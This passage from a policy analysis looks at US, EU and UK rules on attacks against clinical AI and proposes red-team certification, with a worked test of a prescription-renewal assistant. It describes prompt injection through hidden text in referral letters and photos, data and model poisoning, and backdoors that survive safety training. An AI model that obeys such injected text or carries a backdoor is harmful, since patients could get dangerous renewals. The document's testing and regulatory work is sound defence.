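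Annex I of the regulation contains the security requirements. Manufacturers must develop software according to the state of the art, taking account of risk management and information security. They must specify the IT security measures the software needs to run safely and protect devices, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could stop them from working as intended.

None of these provisions mentions data poisoning, adversarial examples or prompt injection. The term "unauthorised access" fits an intruder in an image archive, but it fits poorly when a referral letter containing hidden text arrives in the usual way. The duty to follow the state of the art is more useful, because researchers have repeatedly shown that language models follow text hidden in records. A notified body could reasonably ask what a manufacturer has done about it.

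In 2019 the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together national regulators, published non-binding guidance on these requirements. The guidance suggests security tests such as fuzzing, vulnerability scanning and penetration testing, but it was written before hospitals had assistants built on large language models.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the first binding law covering medical devices to list several of these attacks by name. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs assessment by a notified body. That includes most AI used in diagnosis and treatment.

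Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. They must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, manufacturers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for five kinds of problem:

- **Data poisoning:** attacks that manipulate the training data.
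- **Model poisoning:** attacks on pre-trained components, such as a tampered public model.
- **Adversarial examples, or model evasion:** inputs designed to make the model err.
- **Confidentiality attacks:** for example, attempts to extract patients' data from the model.
- **Model flaws:** weaknesses in the model itself.

The list does not name prompt injection, but the description of adversarial examples is broad enough to cover it, since a hidden instruction in a discharge letter is an input designed to make the model err. The general duty to resist manipulation of outputs also supports this reading. But the phrase "unauthorised third parties" leaves some doubt about direct injection. A patient who logs in to a clinic's chatbot is an authorised user, although not authorised to change how it works. Similarly, a clerk at the referring clinic is authorised to write the letter. A manufacturer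 could argue that neither case is covered, but it would be safer to plan for both.

The EU AI Act leaves the required level of protection open by using the words "appropriate" and "where appropriate". It requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring robustness, but sets no minimum threshold itself.

Article 9 requires manufacturers to test high-risk systems before sale against metrics and thresholds they set in advance, but Article 15 does not explicitly require a red-team test. A manufacturer that ran only ordinary accuracy tests would struggle to show that it had measures against poisoning and evasion, so some kind of attack test seems necessary in practice.

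Hospitals may benefit most from Article 13, which requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the manufacturer has tested, and any known circumstances that could affect them. If manufacturers included attack results in those instructions, buyers could compare products.

### Adversarial testing of the largest general models

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, and to conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce such risks. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

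A model counts as having systemic risk if it is among the most capable. The Act presumes this when training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters, $N$, by the number of training tokens, $D$, and by 6:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

For Llama-3.3-70B, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens, this gives

$$6\times(70\times10^{9})\times(15\times10^{12})\approx 6.3\times10^{24}$$

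which is below the threshold. The Commission could still designate such a model individually, but the presumption would not apply. This was the more vulnerable of the two models in Sakib and colleagues' experiment. A hospital can therefore build an assistant on a model that nobody had to attack first.

Even for a model above the threshold, the required tests are meant to address systemic risks, which are large-scale ones such as help with making weapons or a loss of control over the model. A provider could meet its duty without ever testing the model with a false guideline in a patient's record. The tests also cover the general model rather than the clinical product, which has its own instructions, search tool and permissions.

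The explicit duty to run adversarial tests applies to general models and does not concern individual patients, while the rules for medical devices name the attacks but do not explicitly require anyone to test for them. A device manufacturer could usefully ask its model supplier for the Article 55 test results, but it would still need to run adversarial tests on its own product.

### The new date for medical devices

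The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The EU's 2026 "digital omnibus", a package that amends several digital laws, keeps medical devices under those rules but moves the date to 2 August 2028. An amendment takes legal effect only after formal adoption and publication in the EU's Official Journal, so the binding deadline for manufacturers is the one in the published text.

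Article 15 does little for patients before that date. High-risk systems already on the market by then may be exempt for longer, because the Act covers them only if their design later changes significantly. A manufacturer that launches an assistant in July 2028 could therefore avoid the new rules until its next major redesign. Replacing the underlying language model might count as a significant change, but the Act does not specify this.

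The Medical Device Regulation applies in the meantime. A notified body that assesses an AI device in 2027 can ask about poisoning as part of risk management, but it can't yet rely on the list of attacks in Article 15 of the EU AI Act.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed, separately from the omnibus, to simplify the Medical Device Regulation. The proposal would move medical devices to a different section of the AI Act's annex of product laws, so Article 15 would no longer apply to them directly. Instead, the Commission would have to take the Act's requirements into account when it wrote detailed rules under the device legislation. The European Parliament and the Council must agree to the proposal before it can take effect.

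Delays to technical standards are one reason for the later date. A harmonised standard translates a legal requirement into specific methods, and if a manufacturer follows it, its product is presumed to comply. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing such standards for the AI Act, including one on cybersecurity, but they missed their original 2025 deadline. Without the cybersecurity standard, each manufacturer and notified body has to decide which defences against data poisoning are appropriate.

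### The United Kingdom

In January 2025, the UK government published a voluntary code of practice for the cybersecurity of AI systems in general. The code lists data poisoning and indirect prompt injection as distinctive risks, and says developers should test the security of their systems before release. The medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, separately decides whether a medical product can go on sale, and is still working out how to treat generative AI. Its officials discussed possible frameworks with their US counterparts in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

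### Which rules name which attacks

| Rule and status | Data poisoning | Adversarial examples | Prompt injection | Adversarial testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Section 524B (US):** binding for cyber devices | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| **FDA security guidance, February 2026:** advice for all devices with security risks | Not named in the main text | Not named in the main text | Not named in the main text | Recommends abuse cases, fuzzing and penetration tests |
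| **FDA draft on AI devices, January 2025:** not final | Named | Named as model evasion | Not among the listed threats | Fuzzing and penetration test results |
| **AAMI CR515:2025:** voluntary, recognised by the FDA | Named | Named | Not among Hogan Lovells' examples | Guidance on threat models |
| **FDA discussion paper, August 2026:** no legal force | Not among the ten test areas | Not among the ten test areas | Named | Proposed as part of standard tests |
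| **Medical Device Regulation (EU):** binding for devices | Not named | Not named | Not named | General duty to verify and validate software |
| **AI Act, Article 15 (EU):** for most AI devices, from August 2028 | Named, with model poisoning | Named | Not named, probably covered | No explicit duty |
| **AI Act, Article 55 (EU):** binding now for the largest general models | Not named | Not named | Not named | Required, for systemic risks |

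## What certification should require

No US or EU rule now in force explicitly requires a manufacturer to test its clinical AI by attacking it before sale. Several groups of researchers want such a requirement, and they disagree mainly about who should do the testing.

### The researchers' proposals

Goh and colleagues give the most detailed plan. A language model would have to pass two stages before a hospital used it.

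1. **Data provenance.** The developer documents where the training data came from, who curated it and how they filtered it. For a model fine-tuned on clinical notes, this would include the record systems and dates the notes came from. The hospital's IT security team checks the documents.
2. **Model integrity.** The developer shows where the base model came from and lists every later modification. The IT security team verifies this and tests for backdoors. A clinical governance committee, which decides how staff may use the tool, tests its performance, its response to unsafe requests and its reasoning in realistic cases.

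A model that passes certification starts with one task that has clear limits. Before allowing wider use, the hospital reviews what data the model reads, what it can do and how it could fail.

Goh and colleagues want the hospital to reject a model that fails the second stage and escalate the case. Because the model has already passed the earlier checks, the failure may be a sign of tampering designed to avoid detection. Escalation also protects others, because the rejected model would keep running elsewhere if the hospital quietly bought a different product.

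The framework proposed by Goh and colleagues has two weak points. They expect tests of clinical reasoning to expose a poisoned model, because its faulty logic should show in a long management plan. That could work for a planted false claim, but a model with a backdoor may reason well until the trigger appears in its input. The framework also assigns backdoor testing to hospital IT departments, but Abtahi and colleagues write that many health-care institutions lack the expertise and infrastructure for this kind of defence. Goh and colleagues call their framework conceptual and say that it still needs validation in real hospitals.

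Hospitals and doctors want the opposite division of labour. Provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Certification could settle much of this argument by having a skilled tester examine the product once, so that each hospital would check only what is specific to its site, such as which outside documents reach the model.

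Abtahi and colleagues ask regulators for adversarial tests before sale (including tests for poisoning), continuous monitoring for signs of poisoning, and a system for reporting suspected attacks. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee and colleagues also want regulators to make adversarial testing mandatory and hospitals to audit unsafe outputs.

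*Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* says that China's regulator lists adversarial tests under "if applicable" and treats them less strictly than its other requirements. A manufacturer could therefore argue that the tests don't apply to its product.

### Eight requirements

These proposals, together with the evidence on attacks, suggest eight requirements.

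| Requirement | Evidence that would satisfy it | Who can produce it | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written threat model | Attackers, routes and worst outcomes, with a test for each | Manufacturer, with clinicians | Attacks that nobody thought of |
| Proof of origin | Signed records for the data, the base model and every later change | Model developer and manufacturer | Whether a trusted source supplied false data |
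| Backdoor checks | File comparison, trigger search, tests with likely triggers | Model developer, or a tester with access to the parameters | That the model has no backdoor |
| Adaptive red-team test | A log of every attempt on the finished product, with controls | Independent testers | Resistance to stronger attackers or other routes |
| Limits by severity | Limits set before the test, and results at each level of harm | Clinicians and regulator set them; testers measure | How many patients would be injured in practice |
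| Independent testers | A contract that lets the testers choose the attacks and report every result | Testers and manufacturer | Whether the testers are any good |
| Retesting | Results for each new version beside those for the certified one | Manufacturer; independent testers after large changes | Changes a supplier makes without telling anyone |
| Incident reporting | Stored inputs and outputs, a staffed reporting channel, deadlines | Hospitals and manufacturer | Attacks that nobody recognises |

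Certification should require a threat model first because the other requirements depend on it. *Regulatory Approaches to Cybersecurity Risk Management for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*, a comparison of Korean, US and EU rules, points out that a threat model helps a manufacturer choose safeguards, tests and what to monitor after release. The threat model should also list the attackers the manufacturer has decided to ignore. If the manufacturer has excluded a clerk at a referring clinic, for example, a reviewer can then object before anyone has spent money on testing.

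Proof of origin is hardest to get for commercial models because their developers rarely reveal their training data. The confidential file suggested by the FDA would help, but submitting one would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). Goh and colleagues recommend extra scrutiny when nobody can independently audit the training. A certifier could also restrict what such a product may do, for example by letting it draft orders but not send them.

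A manufacturer can't skip the backdoor checks by promising that it has trained the model to be safe. Goh and colleagues cite research at Anthropic in which backdoors survived the three main kinds of safety training, including training on attacks. Since no check can rule out a backdoor, the certificate should list the checks that were done, without stating that the model has no backdoors.

Lee and colleagues offer a usable method for grading severity. Five board-certified clinicians discussed each scenario's likely consequences, whether they were reversible, and whether regulators had declared the treatment contraindicated, then assigned it one of three levels of harm. Because they graded scenarios and not answers, a certifier could do the same before a test begins, when nobody knows which grades would suit the manufacturer.

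Manufacturers need to know when something has changed so that they can retest. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering a range of controls for updates, from internal paperwork to prior authorisation, and asks how manufacturers should detect changes to another company's model. The simplest answer is a contract that fixes the model version. After a small change to the developer's instructions, the manufacturer might only need to repeat the earlier attacks and controls, but a new base model would require repeating the whole test.

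Incident reports should cover suspected attacks that hurt nobody, because these may be the only warning. Reports also have to reach someone who can act on them. Doctronic's support desk, for example, closed Mindgard's report twice.

### A worked example: renewing prescriptions

Suppose a company wants to certify an assistant that renews prescriptions without a doctor's prior approval. The assistant is fictional but resembles the system in Utah, and **every number in this example is illustrative**.

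The FDA's discussion paper would judge risk on one scale for how independently the software acts and another for how much harm a wrong output could do. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives prescribing medication as an example of a fully autonomous function, which is the top of the independence scale. Blood thinners would put the assistant near the top of the harm scale.

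The threat model has two attackers: a patient who wants a drug without an appointment, and someone who can edit letters at an outside clinic. Neither can reach the pharmacy database or the company's code, which ordinary security tests cover.

Clinicians write 600 fictional cases in which a careful doctor would refuse to renew the patient's prescription. In 300 of them, a renewal could cause severe harm, as with apixaban for someone who had a bleeding ulcer last month. In the other 300, the harm would be temporary. The material the assistant reads always includes the reason to refuse, because it would be unfair to expect the assistant to detect a lie that nothing in the material reveals.

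| Route | What the attackers may change | Attempts per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | The patient's messages | 50 |
| Photograph | Words on or near the pill-bottle label | 20 |
| Outside records | One paragraph of an imported letter | 20 |
| Likely triggers | Odd phrases, clinic templates, marks on images | 20 |

That makes 66,000 attempts, most of which software can carry out. People design the opening attacks and take over the promising ones. Scoring is easy because it only requires checking whether an order reached a dummy pharmacy, so no language model has to judge the wording of an answer.

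Each patient also goes through the test once without an attack, as a control. Another 600 patients make suitable renewal requests, and the assistant must grant at least 80% of them, because otherwise a product that sent everyone to a doctor would pass.

A patient counts as a failure if any attempt succeeds. On each route, the limits are:

- **Severe harm:** no failures among 300 patients.
- **Temporary harm:** at most 8 failures among 300 patients.
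- **Fixed rules:** no renewal of an unlisted drug and no change of dose in any attempt, since ordinary code should never allow either.

With no failures among 300 patients, the same kind of calculation as in earlier sections gives 95% confidence that the true rate of severe harm is below 1%. With 8 or fewer failures, it gives the same confidence that the rate of temporary harm is below 5%. Both figures apply only to attackers like those in the test.

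A 1% limit may sound too generous, since as many as ten in every 1,000 high-risk patients who used these attacks could get a dangerous renewal. To show a rate below 0.1%, clinicians would have to write roughly 3,000 high-risk patient cases instead of 300. A regulator might prefer to accept the smaller test and still require a doctor to approve renewals of blood thinners.

The zero limit can also fail a fairly good product. If the true rate were one in 1,000 on each route, and the results were independent, the chance of at least one severe failure in the 1,200 high-risk tests would be

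$$1-0.999^{1200}\approx 0.70$$

A single severe failure should therefore stop the certification and start an investigation, but it need not rule out certifying the product later. Suppose an imported letter falsely says that a specialist has cleared the patient with the ulcer to restart apixaban. A careful doctor would phone the specialist, but the assistant sends the renewal.

1. The testers repeat the case without the false paragraph. If the assistant still renews, the fault is an ordinary safety error, which the company has to fix anyway.
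2. Certification stops for every drug with the same weakness, which here means all the blood thinners.
3. The company finds out why the letter outweighed the hospital's own record of the ulcer.
4. It adds a rule outside the model, so that any recent bleeding diagnosis sends the case to a doctor. A sentence telling the model to be more careful would not be enough.
5. The testers write 300 new high-risk patients and attack every route again, this time knowing about the new rule.

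Repeated testing makes a product more likely to pass by luck. A product with a 1% rate on one route has about a 5% chance of passing that part of the test. Its chance of passing at least once rises to 14% with three fresh tests and about 40% with ten. The company should have to declare every test it has commissioned, including those by testers it no longer uses, and the sample should grow after each failure.

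If the same fault appeared after launch, the company would require a doctor's approval for blood thinners from that day. It would then search its logs for renewals that relied on outside letters, contact the patients who received them and report the incident to the regulator.

### Fixed limits or case-by-case judgment

People will dispute any such numbers. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA's paper drew more than 500 comments, with widely varying advice. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that the FDA's paper discusses performance standards without explaining how a manufacturer should set its acceptance criteria. The FDA has not specified sample sizes either.

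The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks for objective criteria with worked examples, so that reviewers treat similar devices alike. It also warns that abrupt lines between risk categories would encourage companies to design around the line instead of reducing the risk. A pass limit has the same drawback, since a product with eight failures could pass while one with nine is rejected on nearly the same evidence.

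The FDA's paper suggests comparing a device with a panel of clinicians or with the median clinician, according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). An attack test could likewise give doctors the same records as the software, including the false letters. A 1% limit on the software's wrongful apixaban renewals would look strict if doctors made that error for 4% of the patients, but lax if they never made it.

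The comparison works less well for text that only software reads, such as tiny white type, which would not fool a doctor. It also does not account for scale, since a trick that works on the software once can spread to every user. A published limit for severe harm would give companies a clear target where the stakes are highest, and reviewers could use their judgment about anything milder.

### Testing the model or the product

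The FDA's discussion paper sensibly leans towards testing the whole product. A permission check can stop an attack that has succeeded against the model, so testing the model alone could overstate the danger.

Requiring tests only of finished products would make dozens of manufacturers repeat the same work on a handful of models. Most manufacturers also couldn't search the models for backdoors, because they don't have the parameters. The model's developer is best placed to do those checks once and share the results in confidence. Each manufacturer would still attack its own product, since the developer doesn't know what letters and photographs the product handles or what permissions it has.

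The FDA also worries that the usual testing on a representative sample won't work for generative AI because it accepts too many possible inputs, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. Red-team testing depends less on such a sample because it searches for inputs that make the system fail.

### Independent testers

A manufacturer knows its product best and should attack it throughout development. It also has an interest in a good result, as does a testing firm that hopes for repeat business. Arnold & Porter report that the FDA is considering whether qualified third parties could run benchmarks, maintain the test data and judge the answers.

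Someone would have to supervise the testers. Troy Tazbaz, then head of the FDA's digital health centre, said the agency had no authority to regulate private AI assurance labs, according to Medtech Insight's *AI Assurance Lab Concept Leaves Potential Regulatory Gap*. Even without new powers, the FDA could refuse to rely on a report unless the testers had chosen the attacks, disclosed who paid them and submitted the full results themselves.

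Europe could use its existing notified bodies, which national authorities designate and supervise. These bodies would need to hire or contract people who can attack language models, and such people are in demand elsewhere. A regulator could also assign testers from an approved list to prevent manufacturers from choosing a lenient one.

### Duplicated rules and the cost to small firms

MedTech Europe, the trade body for European device makers, argues in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that the medical device rules are already rigorous, and that a second set under the AI Act adds complexity and delay without raising the standard. It wants the AI requirements built into the device rules, with a single assessment.

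DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) says that avoiding a double assessment saves a typical small manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year. The figure comes from a report by the German AI Association and applies to manufacturers the EU has exempted from double assessment, chiefly makers of machinery. It was not measured for medical device companies, and it covers compliance in general, of which attack testing would be only a part. Still, DIGITALEUROPE says that 95% of Europe's medical technology companies are small firms or scale-ups, and a large fixed cost would burden them most.

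The industry is right that having two bodies check the same evidence does little for patients. Its claim that the existing device rules are enough is weaker, because those rules don't mention any of the attacks described here. A single red-team report accepted under both laws would avoid this duplication while keeping the test.

The amount of testing should also depend on the product. An AI scribe whose notes a doctor signs might need a test with only one attack route and 100 invented patients, a small fraction of the renewal assistant's test. Clinicians' time is likely to be the largest expense, so regulators could cut costs further by maintaining a shared, secret stock of invented patients.

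The American Hospital Association wants oversight after sale to focus on higher-risk devices and asks the FDA to address hospitals' shortages of infrastructure and resources, according to the trade magazine 24x7. Those shortages alone would cause a certification scheme to fail if it left every small hospital to run its own red team.

Another way to save money is to ask for less evidence before sale and more afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, argues that this would save companies time and money while giving the FDA more evidence. Lenz is doubtful, because in her experience the agency has been reluctant to do this even where its guidance allows it. The approach seems poorly suited to protecting against attacks, because an attacker may wait until the product has thousands of users.

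### Publishing the results

Buyers need attack results to compare products, but publishing everything may help attackers. Lee and colleagues compromised by publishing one redacted example of their attack text and offering the complete versions only to journal editors and qualified reviewers, under controlled conditions.

Certification could follow the same pattern. The public summary would give the product version, the attack routes, the number of attempts and the failures at each level of harm. The working attack texts and the unused test patients would go only to the regulator and to other manufacturers whose products share the weakness. An attacker could not learn how to obtain an unsuitable renewal from a statement that 6 of 300 patients got one, though a company may object that even a failure rate helps attackers.

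Voluntary publication has a poor record. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review of 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Clinical studies were not publicly reported for 44% of the devices, and another 24% had no clinical performance study. Attack results are more embarrassing than accuracy figures, so companies would probably publish even fewer unless required to.

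Secrecy also needs a time limit, or a company could hide a fault indefinitely by never fixing it. Mindgard disclosed the problem publicly 39 days after first telling Doctronic about it. A certification rule could set the limit in advance, with a shorter one for faults that could cause severe harm.

### Uses that may have to wait

Lee and colleagues conclude that it is too early to let patients use medical language models directly. Abtahi and colleagues ask whether opaque models belong in life-or-death decisions. They prefer systems whose structure limits what can go wrong, such as Dynasmile, which reduces video of a patient's smile to 13 facial landmarks and 8 measurements. If a poisoned model placed a landmark somewhere anatomically impossible, the error would be detectable. A wrong but anatomically possible measurement could still go unnoticed, and few medical decisions can be based on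 only 8 measurements.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposes treating every tool for patients as high-risk. It distinguishes software that gives a patient something to discuss at the next appointment from software that recommends an immediate change of medication. Refusing certification also carries a risk, because patients who can't use a certified assistant may ask a general chatbot instead, which usually falls outside the device rules.

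Certification should require that injected text can't cause severe harm without passing a check that the text can't influence. This is more practical than a ban until injection is impossible, which could last indefinitely because a language model reads instructions and data through the same channel. An assistant that renews acne cream would easily meet the requirement. An assistant that renews apixaban would meet it only if each renewal also required a recent laboratory result or a doctor's review of the original records. An agent that started opioids based on a conversation alone would not meet it.

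Advice given directly to patients is the hardest case because there is no order to block and no clinician to check the answer. A pregnant woman could be told that thalidomide is safe and act on it. For questions like this, a certifier could require the software to take its treatment advice from a fixed protocol and use the language model only to conduct the conversation. If the company can't build it that way, it is reasonable to refuse certification.

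Hospitals will face these choices before regulators settle them. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came only years later. It says generative AI could follow the same course. Until then, a hospital can write the requirements into its purchasing contracts, starting with a fixed model version, the full red-team report and a duty to disclose attacks.
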